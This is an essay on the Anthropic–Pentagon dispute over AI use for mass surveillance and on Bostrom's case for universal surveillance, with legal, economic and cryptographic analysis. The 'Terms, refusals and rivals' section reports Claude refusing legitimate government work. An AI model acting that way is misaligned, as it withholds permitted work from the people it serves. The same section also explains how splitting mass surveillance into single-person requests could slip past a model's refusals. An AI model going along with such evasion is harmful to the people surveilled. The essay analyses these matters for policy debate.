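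In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the verbs around it. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). National Law Review observes that the majority's reading could cover any software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

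The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the difference in wording does not explain. Lin cited the timing of the punishment, a day after Amodei's public refusal, and Hegseth's complaints about the company's "arrogance". The majority reasoned that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, until the company rejected a contract term. Both accounts could be partly true. It is hard to see how the boycott would protect military software, but the Pentagon might well have dropped a vendor that refused the same term and said nothing publicly.

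On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and the case had not reached the Supreme Court. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while other agencies remain free to use it.

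### What "lawful" surveillance already includes

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But American law has no general ban on mass surveillance. It restricts particular ways of collecting information, and buying it is one of the least restricted. Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance could therefore have barred the department from uses that the law allows.

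The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but courts have long held that it gives much weaker protection to information people hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records, and held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of them. That case was about records the government forces a company to provide, but data brokers sell similar records, gathered from phone apps, to anyone who pays. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought.

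An advisory report to the Director of National Intelligence, released in 2023, concluded that the data on sale covered nearly everyone. Much of it was so sensitive that agencies could once have obtained it only by targeting particular people, if at all. Military intelligence rules require an authorized purpose, such as counter-intelligence, but the executive branch writes and interprets them. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the bill lapsed because the Senate didn't vote on it.

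These rules did less harm when analysis needed people, because an agency that bought data on everybody could examine only a few of them. The Defense Intelligence Agency said it had authorized searches of Americans' location data five times in two and a half years. If an analyst took an hour to write a short report on one person's movements, purchases and contacts, covering all 340 million Americans would occupy about 190,000 analysts for a year and cost some $19 billion, at $100,000 per analyst. If a model did the work instead, reading 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words) per person at $1 per million tokens, it would cost $6.8 million.

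The prices are illustrative, but the gap is so wide that a tenfold error would hardly matter. If the agency may lawfully buy and read the data, the second project is as lawful as the first under the law of purchases. The shortage of analysts used to protect people, much as the cost of following a suspect did, without Congress having to pass a law.

### Terms, refusals and rivals

A vendor's terms might forbid such a project even if the law does not, but Anthropic had no way to enforce its terms. According to Lin's order, the company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. OpenAI, by contrast, can read a farmer's messages in Brazil and alert the police. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or a lawsuit.

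A refusal trained into the model doesn't require anyone to monitor how the model is used. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan account that names the wrong author for the majority opinion, reports that Claude has refused government work, including threat assessments and intercepted messages that described violence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met similar refusals in 2025 because it was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix them. None of these refusals involved mass surveillance, and they support the Pentagon's complaint more than the idea of refusal as a safeguard, because the model seems to have blocked legitimate work.

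A model might also fail to recognize mass surveillance if an agency split it into 340 million separate requests, each for one person's movements. Each request would look like part of an ordinary investigation, and a model that kept no memory between requests could not tell how many had come before.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this safeguard legally risky as well. Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic could enforce its terms through training, the department could fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". The Pentagon therefore has less reason to exclude a vendor that cannot enforce its terms than one whose model will refuse. The proposal that developers train models not to help with a coup faces the same problem. Such a refusal is compatible with "all lawful uses", but a Secretary who wanted a more obedient model could say that nobody knew what else this one might refuse.

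Competition between vendors mostly works against limits, since the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It said the agreement permitted all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance. In March it announced more wording against the deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data. Amodei told his staff the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". If OpenAI described the wording correctly, the Pentagon gave a rival some of what it had denied Anthropic, though the protection still depends on how the department's lawyers interpret "deliberate".

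Even if every vendor refused, that would not stop a government for long. If open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, as Epoch estimated, a government could wait that long and run one on its own servers without accepting anyone's terms. Sorting location records probably doesn't require the best model anyway.

Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic told Lin that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It could survive that loss, and it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small company that earned half its income from military contracts would find it much harder to refuse. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

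### Whether a company should have a say

Hegseth believes the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate, "not unelected tech executives". The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the president and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This is a serious argument even for people who like Anthropic's two exclusions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can stop funding a programme, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Another company with the same freedom might hinder a war its owners disliked, or block surveillance that would have caught someone building a weapon.

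The usual reply is that a company isn't governing when it declines to sell something. Anthropic stated its terms openly, and the department could buy from somebody else. If elected officials thought Claude indispensable, they could ask Congress to pass a law compelling Anthropic to supply it, and defend that law in public. Elected officials also have to act within the law, and Hegseth ordered a boycott that his own lawyers could not defend.

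I think the reply is right about the boycott, but it implies that a refusal leaves the government free only if the government can easily get the same thing elsewhere, and then the refusal protects hardly anyone. If Anthropic were the only company with a good enough model, its refusal could stop the surveillance, but Hegseth would then be right to call it a veto. In early 2026 the Pentagon was closer to relying on Anthropic alone than his talk of other vendors suggests, since it kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

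A vendor's refusal can still force a government to argue for a programme it might otherwise have begun quietly, and give legislators a few months to act. Only legislation would apply to every vendor and to the government's own models. Congress could require a warrant before an agency analyses data it has bought about an American, or limit how many people a single search may cover. The law could make an exception for emergencies, with a judge deciding whether there was one.

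Anthropic's exclusion had no such exception. Taken literally, it would forbid Bostrom's Panopticon in the United States even if its only purpose were to find people building bombs from glass and batteries. The exclusion did not protect foreigners, whose communications the policy let the Pentagon analyse. Preventive policing against the worst pathogens would have to cover foreigners as well.

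## Weighing catastrophic misuse against tyranny

Whether policing on that scale would be worth its risks depends on how likely a catastrophic attack is, and on how likely and how bad a resulting tyranny would be. Bostrom says that the strength of his argument for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. An inequality makes the comparison explicit. Strong surveillance is worth building if

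*v* × *r* > *t* × *k*

where

- *v* is the chance that a Type-1 vulnerability opens;
- *r* is how far the system would cut the chance of devastation if one did;
- *t* is the chance of lasting tyranny that the system adds;
- *k* is how bad lasting tyranny is, as a multiple of devastation.

Suppose *v* is 10 per cent, *r* is 50 percentage points and *t* is 3 per cent. The left side is 5 per cent. If tyranny is as bad as devastation (*k* = 1), the right side is 3 per cent and the system is worth building. If tyranny is twice as bad (*k* = 2), the right side is 6 per cent and it isn't. The answer changes when *k* is about 1.7, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to build the system.

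Nobody can measure *k*, but rough arithmetic shows how widely it can vary. Suppose devastation kills 15 per cent of one generation and later generations recover fully, while tyranny makes life 30 per cent worse for 1,000 years, or about 12 lifetimes. Tyranny is then about 25 times as bad as devastation, so *k* is about 25. But if the weapon would kill everyone, and the tyranny would last only as long as humanity would otherwise have survived, *k* is 0.3. The same system could therefore be worth adopting to stop a weapon that would kill everyone, but far too dangerous to adopt against one that would kill 15 per cent of people.

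### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The formula covers two unlikely disasters but omits the everyday effects of surveillance. Bostrom worries that an intolerant majority could pursue people whose unusual lives or opinions now go unnoticed, and that people who think everything is on the record might become bland and guarded. He also expects benefits, including less crime, milder punishments and more trust between strangers.

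These everyday effects can easily decide the matter because they are nearly certain. A 5 per cent chance of a devastation that kills 15 per cent of people is an expected loss of 0.75 per cent of all lives. If wearing a camera made everyone's life more than about 0.75 per cent worse, that would cancel the benefit of preventing the devastation, even with no risk of tyranny. The everyday benefits can also be large. Roughly 450,000 people are murdered each year, so a system that prevented nearly all murders for fifty years would save more than 20 million lives, over a third of the 60 million it would save on average by preventing devastation.

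A tyranny could itself also cause devastation. Totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. That is about 4 per cent of the world's population in 1950. If those regimes ruled a third of humanity, a world government that killed at the same rate would kill about 12 per cent, close to Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation.

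In a note, Bostrom considers rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today that would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but an AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. He adds that rulers with this technology would often have less reason to kill, since they would already be safe and rich. That reasoning doesn't apply to rulers who kill for an ideology. In the formula, a 30 per cent chance that tyranny causes devastation adds 0.3 to *k*.

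Reversibility matters too. As Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out, people couldn't "vote with their feet" against a world government. Deciding against one also has irreversible consequences if a city is destroyed, but governments that wait can still change their minds if they learn of the danger in time.

### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that we could safely wait for a warning before building the Panopticon, his hypothetical system of universal surveillance. The system would take many years to build and make reliable, and winning political support would take even longer, but a warning might give only days' notice. There might be no usable warning if people deny the danger, or if officials can't explain it without revealing how to make the weapon.

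Even a long warning may not be enough. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers recognized that nuclear weapons might annihilate them. Eliminating most of the weapons would have reduced the risk and, by Bostrom's estimate, saved more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

How much this matters depends on *w*, the chance that governments would have time to build the system after the danger appeared. With the figures above and *k* at 1, building now is worth 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points. If *w* is 20 per cent, waiting keeps only a fifth of the protection, but governments risk tyranny only if the danger appears and they have time to build the system. Waiting is worth about 0.9 points in that case, less than building now. If *w* is 50 per cent, waiting is worth about 2.4 points, so it is better.

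Bostrom suggests a compromise in which governments build the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance but use it far below its full extent. This would spare people most of the everyday harm, but it would probably work less well than a system in constant use. Someone who finished a weapon before officials switched the cameras on would have avoided being watched while building it, when monitoring is most useful. Operators also couldn't know whether a system that had never run at full scale met the very low miss rate that the worst pathogens require.

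### Turnkey totalitarianism

A standby system would also be available to whoever governs next, a danger that Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law scrupulously for years, but the system would be "difficult to dismantle" and too powerful if the wrong people gained control of it. Sanchez says they might act out of panic or misplaced confidence in their own judgement of the public good, as well as malice.

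The risk accumulates for as long as the system exists. A 3 per cent chance of lasting tyranny over fifty years is about 0.06 per cent a year, or one successful takeover in roughly 1,600 years. If somebody tried to use the system to seize total control once a century, the safeguards would have to stop about 94 out of 100 attempts to keep the risk that low. A *t* of 3 per cent is therefore quite optimistic for a country with a history of coups.

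Bostrom replies that a careful project might reduce the risk of tyranny, because it could pre-empt a more dangerous project. If an attack destroyed a city, frightened governments might build a system with no safeguards. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of such a panic, and a 20 per cent chance that a system built in panic leads to lasting tyranny. Without an early project, the risk of tyranny is 6 per cent. If a careful project carries a 3 per cent risk and makes the panicked one unnecessary, it halves the risk. Surveillance then reduces both catastrophic misuse and tyranny, so the value of *k* no longer matters.

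But a frightened government might instead take over the careful system and remove its safeguards. If it did so in half of all panics, the early project would carry its own 3 per cent risk plus another 3 per cent from panics, and the advantage would disappear. American history gives some reason to expect this. In 1978 Congress required a special court's approval for intelligence wiretaps on Americans. In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some of Americans' international communications without that approval.

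Surveillance could also spread without any deliberate project. Bostrom thinks targeted advertising, convenient apps and measures against child abuse could bring society close to total monitoring. If so, the alternative to a well-designed system may be an accidental one with few safeguards, which would strengthen his reply.

### Splitting the key

Bostrom's proposed safeguard is structured transparency, in which several independent parties must give permission before a system can operate, and each decision-maker sees only the information the decision requires. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim as controlling who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents, whereas surveillance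 video that places a suspect in a street also shows everybody else who was there.

For example, a country could appoint five key-holders: a court, a parliamentary committee, a privacy regulator, a panel of randomly chosen citizens and an international inspectorate. A search for people building the easy nuclear bomb might work like this:

1. *Storage.* Each tag encrypts its footage before sending it. The key-holders each have a share of the key, and any four shares can unlock the data.
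2. *Question.* The police submit a narrow query, such as who has placed metal between two sheets of glass and connected a battery.
3. *Approval.* At least four key-holders have to approve the exact wording.
4. *Computation.* Their computers carry out the search together on the protected footage, so nobody watches it.
5. *Answer.* The police learn the number of matches. If there are more than 20, they have to narrow the question. Four key-holders must approve again before the police learn any names.
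6. *Audit log.* Every key-holder keeps a record of each question, vote and answer. Each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so a deletion shows up when they compare copies.

Splitting a secret takes only school algebra. To divide the number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as 7 + 4*x*. The dealer then gives each person the line's height at one of *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore where it crosses the axis. A single point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. This is strictly true in real systems, which use a form of arithmetic with remainders. A cubic curve would require four people instead of two.

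The three people can also calculate with secrets that none of them knows, which cryptographers call secure multi-party computation. Suppose they also hold shares of a second secret, 5, from the line 5 + 2*x*. These shares are 7, 9 and 11. If each person adds their two shares, they get 18, 24 and 30, which lie on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 12, the sum of the two secrets. To multiply secrets, they need to exchange more messages. Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation, including one that classifies video.

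Computer scientists have already designed narrower searches that the police could use. Suppose investigators believe that the same person robbed three banks. They can request the numbers of every phone near each bank during the robbery, but the lists would also show them the movements of thousands of innocent people. Aaron Segal, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford developed a way to compare the lists in encrypted form and reveal only the numbers that appear on all of them.

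The same tools can help with what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem, in which anyone who supervises a powerful observer becomes another one. An outside auditor could confirm that the police ran the approved search correctly without seeing the footage. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) extends this to AI models. Its methods could prove that a model in use is the one auditors examined, so an operator couldn't secretly replace a bomb detector with one that also recognized protest banners.

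They also describe a practical project, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, involving Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. The plan was to use software called PySyft so that outside researchers could audit the companies' recommendation systems without the companies handing over the systems. Such an audit is much easier than searching live video from eight billion people, and the companies had agreed to it.

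### What the cryptography can't guarantee

If the software and devices work as designed, no three of the five key-holders can read the footage or run a forbidden search, whatever a ruler threatens to do to them. But a ruler who captures four can do both, even though the cryptography is working as designed. Requiring more keys makes capture harder but also makes urgent, legitimate requests more likely to fail. The table assumes that each key-holder has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control and, in normal times, a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable or wrongly refusing, and that all these chances are independent.

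| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that a tyrant controls enough | Chance that an urgent request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

For the worst pathogens, the whole system must miss no more than about 0.0013 per cent of attackers. Only the one-key version meets that standard, and it gives almost no protection against tyranny. Key-holders could ease the conflict by approving a search once and letting it run continuously, which would remove the delay before each search. They would then have less control over how the police used it, and would still have to approve the release of each name.

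The assumption that the key-holders are independent matters even more. If one president appoints all five, the risk of capture could be close to 10 per cent no matter how many keys the system requires, and cryptography can't make the key-holders independent.

Some of the strongest privacy tools are also unsuited to finding individuals. Differential privacy adds random noise to an answer so that one person's data can have only a small, strictly limited effect on it. Trask and colleagues recommend it for statistics, such as tracking the spread of a disease. But an alarm that identifies an attacker has to depend heavily on that attacker's data. If a person's behaviour could change the probability of any answer by at most a tenth, the alarm would be almost as likely to go off if they had done nothing.

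Cost is another difficulty. Bluemke and colleagues say that computing on encrypted data takes heavy processing even for simple tasks, and that multi-party computation requires many more messages. If protection made the Panopticon only ten times more expensive, its cost would rise from about 0.9 to 9 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates. Analysing footage inside the tag and sending out only alarms would avoid most of that expense, but everybody would have to trust the tag's manufacturer and whoever updates its software. A ruler could order an update that sent unencrypted video straight to the police, and nothing unusual would appear in the key-holders' log.

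Cryptography also cannot establish which searches are legitimate. A query for everyone who attended a banned meeting can be just as narrow, private and well documented as a query for bomb-makers. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and say that people must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal. Bostrom says that even a system that works as intended might prompt other governments to copy it without the democratic safeguards.

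### Could surveillance make people freer?

Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's Panopticon and suspects there are other solutions, though he doesn't yet know which is most promising. He nevertheless asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

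He is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, considering how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most of its targets. He also points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, little competition and no division of work among people with different motives. Fairly obvious improvements may therefore prevent many of the worst abuses.

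Apple has no police force, which weakens this comparison. Its customers can also leave, journalists can investigate it and courts can fine it. Nielsen thinks surveillance tends toward monopoly more than computing does, so a system that covered everyone would lose some of the protections that may explain the companies' restraint. The record of limited harm he cites is better evidence for dividing power over data than for trusting whoever holds it. He also worries that technical solutions transfer power to the people who build them, and a key-splitting system that few citizens can understand would do that.

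### Whether the danger is growing

The economist Robin Hanson questions both *v* and *r* in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more dangerous with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking or financial crashes, though many people in technology believe they are. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Weapons have become far more lethal, but nuclear bombs are about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

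The record of lone attackers is broadly consistent with this. In 2003 an arsonist killed 192 people on the metro in Daegu, South Korea, and someone with a torch might have killed as many in a crowded wooden theatre centuries earlier. But past trends are a poor guide to weapons that depend on new discoveries, and nobody could have predicted the bomb dropped on Hiroshima from the trend in bombs up to 1938.

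Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, shows how little the record settles. If there has been no event in *m* years, the rule puts the chance of one in the next *n* years at

*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

The chance of an easy weapon of mass destruction appearing in the next 22 years is about 10 per cent if the record is 200 years of modern science, and 1 per cent if it is Kelly's 2,000 years. At the lower figure, surveillance in the original example would be worth building only if lasting tyranny were less than a sixth as bad as devastation. The rule also gives every year equal weight, although humanity now does far more research in a year than it did in a century of Roman times.

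Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Anyone can imagine a weapon that justifies more government or a tyrant who justifies less, and weighing one against the other is very hard. He thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the policy response to fears about nanotechnology. This is a good reason to doubt that *r* would be as high as 50 points. If *r* were 10 points and *v* still 10 per cent, the left side would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It is a weaker reason to ignore extreme scenarios, because a government that ignores them in effect treats their probability as zero. Hanson himself wants to improve the capacity to govern, so that societies can gain its benefits without suffering its failures.

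### Governments as a source of catastrophe

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that Bostrom's remedy would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. Many of the deadliest events in history were famines or massacres that states caused within their own borders. A world government that had to prevent dangerous inventions for centuries would have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and block any technology that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want nuclear weapons, powerful AI and perhaps biological weapons for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case someone else tried to build one.

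Tabarrok adds that having the power to solve a problem doesn't give a government the incentive to do so. States could tax carbon, but many subsidize fossil fuels instead. A world government would be even harder for voters to monitor, and an interest group that captured it could spread the costs of its demands over billions of people.

A commenter replies that Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom doesn't offer a cure for everything and discusses the danger of totalitarianism himself. This is fair but doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that states have killed far more people than lone attackers partly because lone attackers have never had comparable weapons. The historical death toll is therefore good evidence for a high *t* and *k*, but weak evidence about *v*. Bostrom also argues only for the capacity to stop acts that nearly everyone abhors. The incentives Tabarrok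 describes suggest that such a limit would be hard to maintain, so the independence of the key-holders is very important.

Tabarrok proposes faster and broader invention as an alternative. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, having more inventors at work makes it more likely that the antidote is found before the weapon or soon after. Suppose an antidote normally arrives ten years after the weapon, and each year in between carries a 20 per cent chance of devastation. The chance of surviving the gap is 11 per cent. If research goes twice as fast, the gap lasts five years and the chance rises to 33 per cent.

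But this works only if attacks are rare relative to the length of the gap. If 8,000 people want to use the weapon and many of them can do it within a month, a five-year gap is no better than a ten-year one. Faster research could also bring the next weapon sooner, and some weapons may have no antidote. Tabarrok accepts that a moderate increase in international policing of the most dangerous technologies might be worthwhile, so he and Bostrom may agree on measures such as inspecting high-risk laboratories.

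### How long tyranny lasts

The economist Bryan Caplan worries more about permanence. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his argument, he says the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

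AI could weaken this source of relief, since a ruler might leave the state to systems that kept pursuing the ruler's goals. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could be the excuse for creating it. Officials who want surveillance powers have an incentive to overestimate *v*.

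His estimate is also a reason not to be too alarmed. Spread evenly over the millennium, a 5 per cent chance is about 0.25 per cent in any fifty years. For *t* to be 3 per cent over fifty years, surveillance would have to add about twelve times that. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly says that such a regime could arise only through several unlikely steps. The regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then entrench itself.

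But a worldwide surveillance system could make one of those steps much easier. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a tyrant captures a national system, a 20 per cent chance that the regime then comes to dominate the world, and a 50 per cent chance that it lasts, the chance of lasting world tyranny is 3 per cent. If the captured system already controls every country, the tyrant doesn't have to conquer them, and the chance rises to 15 per cent. With the other original figures unchanged, the system is then worth building only if tyranny is less than a third as bad as devastation. Type-1 vulnerabilities may require worldwide coverage, but separate national systems under shared standards would give a tyrant less control than one central system would.

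### Attack, defence or enforcement first

Advanced AI could change every number in the inequality, and much depends on whether it first makes attack, defence or enforcement easier. The figures in the table are invented.

| What AI delivers first | *v* | *r* | *t* | Build if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100% | 10 points | 20% | 0.5 |
| Defence | 2% | 50 points | 3% | 0.3 |
| Enforcement, weak safeguards | 10% | 50 points | 15% | 0.3 |
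| Enforcement, strong safeguards | 10% | 50 points | 1% | 5 |

If the means of attack arrive before the defences, the world is already vulnerable when governments rush to build surveillance. That surveillance is unreliable and easy to abuse, and most of the danger remains even if they build it. If defences arrive first, the case for surveillance is weak because there is much less for it to prevent.

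Setting up AI enforcement before a catastrophic weapon appears is valuable only with strong safeguards. AI could monitor people more accurately, but it could also replace the officers who might refuse a tyrant's orders. If a government installed the system before the people controlling access to it were independent, it would take on most of the risk of tyranny before knowing whether such a weapon existed.

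Even if AI made attack, defense and surveillance possible on the same day, an attack would probably come first. A single attacker needs only a working method and a few weeks. Air filters have to be installed in billions of rooms, and a surveillance system needs laws, equipment and years of testing.

Markets are unlikely to produce the safer order on their own, since private buyers tend to spend too little on protection. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products cause. This could make them more careful, but governments would have to anticipate damage that no company could afford to pay for. Governments could also test split keys on something less intrusive than home cameras, such as a shared search for suspicious DNA orders across rival suppliers. If the key-holders proved easy to pressure, governments would learn this before giving them access to anyone's home.
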